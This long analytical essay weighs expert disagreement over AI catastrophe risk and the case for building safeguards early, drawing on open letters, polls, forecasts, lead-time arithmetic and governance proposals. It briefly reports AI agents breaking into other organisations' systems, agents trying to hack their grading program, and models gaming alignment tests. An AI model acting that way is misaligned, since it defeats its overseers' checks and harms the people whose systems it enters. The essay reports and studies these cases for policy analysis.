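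The most recent statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of the AI companies on 28 July. They write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI's abilities will outgrow people's capacity to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories at launch included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that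 Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

The heads of the leading laboratories and prominent researchers have agreed in writing that the danger is real. Apart from Musk in 2023, the laboratory heads have not signed calls to stop their own work. Researchers outside the companies have been more willing to sign them.

### Why signatures can't be counted as votes

We can't tell from a list of signatories what share of a field agrees with a letter, because the list doesn't distinguish people who refused to sign from people who never heard of it. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which the July signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff, or about 4 percent overall. The count would be the same whether everyone at the three companies agreed with the letter but only 4 percent signed it, or only 4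 percent agreed and all of them signed.

People who didn't sign the statement may still agree with it. Suleyman didn't sign the call for a prohibition, but ControlAI quotes him as saying of advanced AI in April 2024 that until people can prove it safe, "we shouldn't be inventing it", which is very close to the statement's demand.

People who sign an open letter may not believe what it says. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories of the pause letter and heard from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read all of it. The respondents signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. They may not be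 typical of the tens of thousands who signed, but they included some of the experts whose names gave the letter its authority.

Organisers can also widen support by choosing vaguer words. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" in the July letter could mean stopping models from hacking other companies or stopping them from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks that was the right choice. It was broad enough for two OpenAI employees to sign for different reasons. Leo Gao signed because he thinks people must slow the race to survive. Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026)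 quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

Russell and Tegmark described the prohibition in the 2025 statement differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark, whose institute wrote the statement, said in a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that "experts want to ban it". Some experts do want a ban, but a list of signatories doesn't show how many.

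### Experts and the public

Unlike open letters, opinion polls report how many people were asked, so readers can see what share of them holds a view. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts the same questions between August and October 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers or given talks for at least one of 21 AI conferences, some of them on policy and ethics.

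| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

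The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to do the country good, but almost as likely to worry that the government would regulate it too little. Optimism about AI therefore isn't evidence of opposition to rules. Among the experts, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in business. The expert figures describe only those who answered, and we can learn little about extinction from worries about jobs and false information.

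Public opinion has barely changed since. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Over the same two years, the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33 to 49 percent, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), so wider use hasn't reassured people. Another Pew report (2026) found that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly.

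Campaigners sometimes overstate what such numbers show. The Future of Life Institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the second figure that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But people who don't support the status quo may want some other policy or have no opinion, and the 64 percent figure comes much closer to measuring opposition to a race.

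### The evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an event at Harvard changed its audience's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across identical surveys taken before and after the event.

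In the Harvard survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment was about 50 percent before the event and about 70 percent afterwards. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent to nearly the same question. The Harvard survey told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers, and AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys.

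But the main reason for such a high starting point is self-selection. Few people go to an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unless the subject already worries them. Suppose 10,000 people are invited, and 1,000 of them think disaster is likely. If 9 percent of that group and 1 percent of the others come, 90 people from each group attend. Half the audience then thinks disaster is likely, although only a tenth of the people invited do.

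Self-selection can't explain the rise during the evening, because the same 89 people answered twice. But the medians make the rise look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure to report more alarm after the talk. They also had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, who might have lowered newcomers' estimates just as much.

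### How a non-expert can choose

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree about something the novice can't check. He proposed looking at five things: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

Goldman thought novices can seldom judge an expert's premises but can notice who answers objections and who doesn't. Huang does badly on this test because he has not supported his estimate of zero with anything stronger than the guesses he criticises. Novices can't use the test to choose between sides that both reply well, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. It can also favour the better speaker, and the Harvard newcomers could not know whether better speaking had swayed them.

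AI Impacts' 2023 survey showed that concern about advanced AI is not a fringe view. But Goldman warned that extra experts add weight only if they have judged at least partly for themselves, so a guru with a hundred obedient followers counts as one opinion. Many AI safety specialists have read the same books, and many sceptics share the habits of one profession, so the opinions within each camp may not be fully independent. The level of agreement also depends on which group is counted, from superforecasters to the people at a safety summit.

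Credentials help you discount Prince Harry's signature, which is not evidence of how likely the danger is. They can't settle the disagreement between Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other, because all three won the Turing Award. They won it for their work on neural networks, and nobody has a qualification in predicting what societies will do with machines smarter than people.

Amodei and Huang both have money at stake, so financial interest isn't a reason to trust one over the other. People with less to gain may deserve more weight, but they disagree too. Hinton, who has left Google, is alarmed, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who work at a university, are much less alarmed.

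**Track record.** A novice can check some expert predictions without understanding how the expert made them. In Goldman's example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Some AI predictions can now be checked in this way. The break-ins of July 2026 count against the confidence in developers that LeCun showed in his 2019 exchange with Russell, even if careless containment was to blame. They don't show that Russell is right about the later steps towards catastrophe. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true, and the 2022 tournament showed that a good record on short-run questions doesn't settle the matter either.

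When no remaining test can show whose estimate of the risk is better, a reader can still average the estimates, weighting each by how much she trusts the person who made it. Hinton's estimate can be treated as 15 percent, the middle of his usual range, and LeCun's as zero. If she trusts them equally, she gets 7.5 percent. If she trusts LeCun nine times as much, she gets 1.5 percent. She gets zero only if she gives Hinton no weight.

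## The argument for starting early

A reader who averages Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe with LeCun's might get 1.5 or 7.5 percent, and still has to decide what to do about it. One popular answer is to enjoy the benefits of today's AI, manage its harms, and start now on safeguards for the far more capable systems that may follow.

### Two stages

Bill Gates gave a short version of this view in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that machines would first do many jobs for us without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". A few decades after that, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. Gates made the good outcome conditional on managing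 it well, though Crowe (2015), in *Bill Gates*, took him to mean that AI would bring no trouble in the near future.

Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek had drawn a similar distinction in the *Independent* the previous May. In *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), they said that AI's short-term effects would depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. In a passage quoted in *We should take Skynet seriously*, they imagined aliens texting that they would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. They complained that little serious research on the problem took place outside four small nonprofit institutes, and asked everyone to consider what could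 be done now to improve the odds.

Gates later became less sure how long the gap between the stages would be. In March 2023, he wrote in *The Age of AI Has Begun* that a machine might one day decide that people were a threat, but that recent advances had not made this problem more urgent. Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. That July he wrote that AI able to learn any subject might take a decade or a century to arrive, and that thinking about it should not come at the expense of more immediate risks. He had kept the order of the stages, but his estimate had widened from "a few decades" to a range that was hard to plan around.

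### The five premises

To get from two stages to a reason for acting today, you need five premises:

1. The harm is likely enough to matter.
2. Safeguards have a long lead time, which is how long they take to develop, agree and put in place.
3. Advanced AI may arrive before they are ready.
4. Early work helps.
5. It costs an acceptable amount.

Anyone who rejects one of these premises can reject the conclusion. If the first three are true, waiting makes the problem worse, but early work might still be useless or too expensive.

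Accepting all five does not require believing that catastrophe is probable or near. Baum (2016) described a stronger argument, common at the time, that the possible catastrophe is large enough to justify action now even if the machines are centuries away. That argument leaves out lead time. If safeguards took ten years to develop and the machines were certain to be two centuries away, people could safely leave the work to their descendants.

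### Is the harm likely enough to matter?

Someone who agrees with the sceptics about the odds can still think the problem deserves funding. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, the lowest group estimate to come from a long, careful debate. If such a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that chance would amount to nearly 10 million expected deaths. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent would amount to 400 million.

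For comparison, American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' estimate is lower, at about 1 in 64,000 a year, but damage to a reactor wouldn't kill everyone.

The premise is weaker if the estimates mean little. In Karger and colleagues' study, a different question format sharply cut the public's estimates. If it cut researchers' 5 percent by the same proportion, their estimate would imply about 400 expected deaths, and few governments would reorganise anything for that. The researchers' reasons for worry would have to be almost worthless for the true chance to be that low, but the possible unreliability of the estimates is still the best ground for rejecting the premise.

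**Pascal's mugging.** Some critics object to ever multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes. In a puzzle that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a vast benefit by magic. You think he is lying, so he promises more. However small a chance you give him, he can name a reward so large that paying has the higher expected value. Paying would be absurd, so something must be wrong with the method. The critics say the case for AI safety relies on the same method.

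The people who are most worried don't think the probability of extinction is tiny. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say they expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They may be badly wrong about how AI will behave, but the comparison with Pascal's mugging doesn't show that they are.

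The objection is stronger when applied to one person's contribution. Suppose a worldwide programme of safeguards lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and 10,000 people work on it. Each of them then accounts for a reduction of about one in ten million, which does sound like the mugger's offer. But one voter or aircraft inspector also makes a tiny difference, and we don't conclude that elections and inspections are pointless. A government deciding whether to fund the programme is deciding on the full 0.1-point reduction.

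The mugger's trick also needs a reward that he can keep raising. If you count only people alive today, the stake can't exceed about eight billion lives, so a small enough probability makes the danger negligible. One chance in a billion of killing everyone is eight expected deaths. If you also count everyone who might ever live, the limit is far higher. With ten million billion future people, a figure of the size philosophers sometimes use, the same probability gives an expected loss of 10 million lives, and tiny probabilities start to outweigh everything else.

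**Longtermism** in its strong form is the view that our duties to people in the far future outweigh our other duties, because there could be so many of them. It raises the stakes of extinction, but the case for starting early doesn't depend on it. Most people alive now should still be alive in 2047, the year by which the surveyed researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at everything. A person who cares only about her own generation and its children has enough reason to want safeguards by then. Even if she discounts future lives by 3 percent a year, 8 million deaths twenty years from now count as much as about 4.4 million today.

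Leaving longtermism out also makes the argument more persuasive. The forum post *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* argues that most people barely care what may happen even twenty years from now, so advocates should talk about the near term. One commenter replied that people ignore distant outcomes mainly because they can't see how their present choices affect those outcomes. If the commenter is right, a concrete account of lead times may persuade people who aren't moved by the large number of future lives at stake.

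People have often predicted disasters and breakthroughs that did not happen. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

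Some alarms look false afterwards because people acted on the danger. India and Pakistan escaped the famines Ehrlich expected partly because of new kinds of wheat, which the agronomist Norman Borlaug had started breeding in Mexico in 1944. Farmers in the two countries didn't grow this wheat on a large scale until the second half of the 1960s. If plant breeders had waited for famine to confirm the danger, they would have started about twenty years too late. But this defence doesn't cover every failed prediction, such as the warnings about GPT-2, which wasn't very dangerous.

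A poor record of past alarms is a good reason to give a low probability, but not zero. If 19 of every 20 such alarms are false, an alarm you know nothing else about has a 5 percent chance of being true, which is also the researchers' median. Every past prediction of extinction has failed, which is unsurprising because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The record of predictions about smaller disasters doesn't have this flaw, and it is a reason to doubt confident dates more than the danger itself.

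### How long safeguards take

The premise about lead time has less evidence behind it than the premise about likelihood, because nobody has yet finished a safeguard against superintelligence, so we don't know how long one takes. We only have lead times for other things, and these vary enormously.

Companies can take some precautions within weeks. OpenAI tightened its models' access to the internet during an eleven-day pause, and Anthropic let in outside evaluators within weeks of Amodei's essay. Laws take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. Agreements between rival states can take longer still. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them in 1987. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened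 in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

Safeguards for advanced AI also depend on science that doesn't exist yet. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game those tests. A regulator can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure, so some of the work has to happen in sequence. To take invented figures, if the measurements took four years, standards based on them three, and an international agreement another three, the whole process would take ten years.

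The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues also gives some indirect evidence on this. In it, 61 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. The median respondent gave roughly an even chance that people could trust at least some leading systems in 2043 to explain their actions accurately. Trustworthy explanations would be one of the most useful safeguards, but the researchers were no more confident of having them by 2043 than of having machines that outperform people at every task by 2047.

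Lead times could also shrink. If AI speeds up research on AI, it may speed up research on safeguards too, and after a serious scare a government can pass a law in weeks. Neither would do much to speed up the slowest steps, such as getting rival governments to trust each other's inspectors.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015, Andrew Ng said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought killer robots might exist in the far future but saw nothing useful to do about them yet. Many people who doubt the danger do so because they doubt that advanced AI will come soon. *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist* observes that people often begin by saying AI wouldn't kill anyone, but turn out to assume that AGI won't come in their lifetimes.

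Mars would also fill up slowly, so the colonists would see overcrowding coming and could send fewer ships. Russell thought a more apt comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison suits 2026 better, because companies are now spending huge sums to build advanced AI as fast as they can. But it assumes that they will succeed, which was the point in dispute.

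Ng's remark contains a claim about timing that simple arithmetic can test. Suppose safeguards take L years and work on them starts in year s. They are ready in year s + L, and society is unprepared if advanced AI arrives first. The chance of being unprepared is therefore

P(arrival before s + L).

Ng is right to wait if this is close to zero. The 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI, for example, gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. On a straight line between those dates, the chance rises by 2 percentage points a year. This example also assumes that safeguards take ten years.

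- If work starts in 2026, they are ready in 2036, and the chance of being unprepared is 10 + 9 × 2 = 28 percent.
- If work starts in 2031, they are ready in 2041, and the chance is 10 + 14 × 2 = 38 percent.

Waiting five years adds 10 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. Suppose being unprepared adds 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction. The delay then adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk, or one chance in a thousand. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8 million expected deaths.

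Every number in this calculation is open to challenge, so here is how changing one, with the others held fixed, affects the result.

| What changes | Unprepared, start in 2026 | Unprepared, start in 2031 | Expected deaths from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 38% | 8 million |
| Safeguards take 5 years | 18% | 28% | 8 million |
| Safeguards take 15 years | 38% | 48% | 8 million |
| The 2022 survey's dates for HLMI: 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060 | 19% | 25% | 5 million |
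| The 2023 dates for full automation of labour: 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 9% | 12% | 2 million |
| Being unprepared adds 0.1 points of risk | 28% | 38% | 0.8 million |
| Being unprepared adds 5 points of risk | 28% | 38% | 40 million |
| Work that starts in 2031 takes only 7 years | 28% | 32% | 3.2 million |

Waiting five years to start adds the same risk however long safeguards take to build. The delay matters only if AI arrives after safeguards started now would be ready but before safeguards started five years later would be. That window is five years long whether safeguards take five years or fifteen, and if the cumulative probability of arrival rises in a straight line, every five-year window has the same 10 percent chance of containing the arrival. A longer lead time does still make society less safe overall.

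The estimate of the added risk matters most and has the least evidence behind it. It also depends on the safeguards working, because having ineffective ones ready would not save anyone.

The forecast dates matter too, and they have been unreliable. Researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last two surveys were only fourteen months apart, yet anyone planning around the 2022 date lost thirteen years of preparation time. Forecasts can also move later. Of 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues asked about in 2016, respondents in the later surveys expected 15 to arrive later than the first group had. If a forecast could be wrong by a decade either way, there is always some chance that the technology will arrive in the next few years, which makes waiting dangerous.

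The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to starting now. People who begin in 2031 would have better models to study and better tools, and might finish in seven years. If they finished in five, they would be ready in 2036, the same year as people who had started in 2026, so waiting would not have delayed the result. This was roughly why Amodei did not want a slowdown in 2023.

In hindsight, waiting in 2015 was a poor choice. If work had started that year, when Ng made his remark, a safeguard that takes ten years to build would have been ready in 2025, a few months before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. But it is unclear whether anyone in 2015 could have designed the right safeguard.

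### If advanced AI is two years away

Some forecasters now expect advanced AI so soon that a ten-year plan looks hopeless. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development substantially. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. On this forecast, AI might go from doing many jobs to being a danger in a few months, rather than the decades Gates had imagined.

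Their main evidence came from METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. This is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on computing power and other inputs as well as labour. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model.

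They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7, gave February 2027. The results agree fairly well, but most of the methods use data from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

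Outsiders can't check much of that data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Reports of the findings can easily omit that uncertainty, though the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) makes clear that this is one group's judgement.

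The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had hardly changed, but in November the group shortened its timelines sharply. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this group publishes its mistakes, which few others do. Still, forecasts that changed this much in three months may change again by spring.

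Suppose they are right anyway. For illustration, let the chance that advanced AI has arrived be 50 percent by the end of 2027, 70 percent by the end of 2028, 90 percent by 2036 and 95 percent by 2041. Only the first figure comes from their forecast, as the middle of their range. If a safeguard takes ten years to build, the chance that AI arrives before it is ready is 90 percent if work starts now and 95 percent if work starts in 2031. Waiting five years adds only 5 points, half as much as with the survey's dates. Although the danger is much closer, starting the ten-year project early does less good because it will probably be late in any case.

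For a safeguard that takes one year, the effect is the reverse. Under the short forecasts, if work starts at the beginning of 2027, there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI will have arrived by the time the safeguard is ready. Starting a year later raises that chance to 70 percent. The extra 20 percentage points amount to 16 million expected deaths, if being unprepared still adds 1 percentage point of extinction risk. With the survey's dates, the same delay adds 1.6 million expected deaths. People who believe the short forecasts should therefore put far more effort into safeguards that can be ready within months, such as stronger containment, monitoring of agents inside the companies, and outside access to the models.

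The alternative is pacing, or deliberately slowing some AI development so that safeguards can keep up. If pacing delays arrival by D years while work on safeguards continues, the chance of being unprepared becomes P(arrival before s + L − D), using the arrival dates people expected without pacing. Slowing AI by a year therefore reduces this chance as much as finishing the safeguards a year sooner. Lifland and colleagues call pausing or pacing "incredibly urgent", and would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they fear what would happen if a misaligned one improved itself.

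Slowing AI development can't make enough time for every safeguard. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in two years, a safeguard that takes ten years to develop would need an eight-year slowdown, and Amodei has spoken of one or two years. A binding agreement to slow down would also take time to put in place, and if it took as long as the Montreal Protocol, it would come far too late. This favours steps that a few companies or governments can take by themselves.

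Slow work is still worth doing because the short forecasts may be wrong. If you give equal weight to those forecasts and the survey's dates, the chance that a ten-year safeguard won't be ready in time is 59 percent if work starts now and 66.5 percent if it starts in 2031. Waiting adds 7.5 percentage points, or 6 million expected deaths, which is not much less than it adds under the survey's dates alone. A government that is unsure about the dates has reason to fund both quick and slow work, and to start with whatever it could finish soonest.

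### Why low risk today does not settle the matter

AI company leaders can reply that their current models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) found a low risk that the company's models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what people intended. METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

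METR's reasons are less comforting than its conclusion that the risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based that conclusion mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

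A baby who can't crawl yet is safe near stairs without a gate, but that safety will end on a date the parents don't choose, so they should be buying a gate already. If METR is right, most of the present safety of Anthropic's models likewise comes from limited ability rather than safeguards, and Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable.

This margin already shows signs of shrinking. A reader's guide to the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its first such report. Models had also scored so high on the company's best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research that the tests could no longer measure improvement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from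 the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much better access for this review than for the one in October.

Someone can be content with today's models and still afraid of later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but said he remained very worried about the future. The break-ins of 2026, which happened after he wrote this, make his judgment of current models harder to defend.

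Watching the risk and acting once it starts to rise would be a sensible policy if the rise were visible early enough. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. The warning would also have to leave enough time to prepare. If a safeguard takes ten years, someone would have to see the danger at least ten years ahead, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

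## Would planning now do any good?

People who start work on safeguards early know the least about what they are guarding against. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee which changes it needs. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people worried about exhaust fumes, they had built their towns around the car.

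AI's version of this problem is the evidence dilemma. Governments that wait for proof may act too late, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the review that Bengio chairs, warned that early precautions based on little evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, much as Collingridge feared that people would get stuck with a bad technology.

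Waiting for better information doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an automated trading tool that many firms use. Regulators who step in early may prevent losses, even though they know little about the flaw. If they wait until they understand it, the losses may already have spread too far to stop.

Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly puts off work on some risks until there is more evidence about the AI abilities involved. It acknowledges that early research may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible or unnecessary, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe.

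### The main kinds of plan

| Plan | What triggers it | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Nothing; it can start at any time | Companies, universities, funders | It studies the wrong kind of AI |
| If-then commitments | A model reaches a set capability | The company | Tests miss the capability, or the company drops the promise |
| Testing and incident reports | A planned release, or an accident | Companies, outside testers, regulators | The model behaves well only in tests |
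| Power to block or delay | A dangerous model, or any much stronger one | A government agency | Officials misjudge the risk or abuse the power |
| International body | A model crosses an agreed threshold | Governments | The leading AI powers stay out |
| Ban on superintelligence | A treaty, until safety conditions are met | The US, China and their partners | Nobody signs, or someone cheats |
| Resilience | Nothing; it can start at any time | Hospitals, banks, utilities, governments | The attack is too strong for the defences |

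The record of early safety research is mixed. Much of the theory written before about 2015 concerned machines with explicit goals and has been hard to apply to today's language models. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei co-wrote, described "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing the task properly. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program grading them. The paper had identified a real problem, though nobody has solved it yet. In 2017 Amodei and others showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Developers now use this method to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which sped up the race.

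If-then commitments directly address the evidence dilemma. A company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will add specified safeguards before releasing it. If the danger never appears, the promise requires little of the company. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these measures are voluntary. They also depend on tests, and models increasingly exploit loopholes in those tests.

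Testing before release works well in aviation. Eguiluz and colleagues report that in 1959 an American or Canadian passenger faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years. They credit regulation, although better engines and navigation must have helped too. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued for similar tests of AI. He compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that legal scholars call this slowness the "pacing problem".

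A law that lets regulators block products can help against dangers that lawmakers never imagined. Eguiluz and colleagues use thalidomide, a drug that left more than 10,000 babies with severe abnormalities, to show why the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962. But Americans largely escaped the disaster because of an older law. After a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, used this power to hold up thalidomide because the evidence for its safety was poor. The law worked against a drug that nobody in Congress had foreseen, although Congress passed it only after people had died.

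### Amodei's plan of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would combine several of these plans. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
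2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models. The government can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.
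5. The law moderates how fast AI's capabilities advance across the industry.

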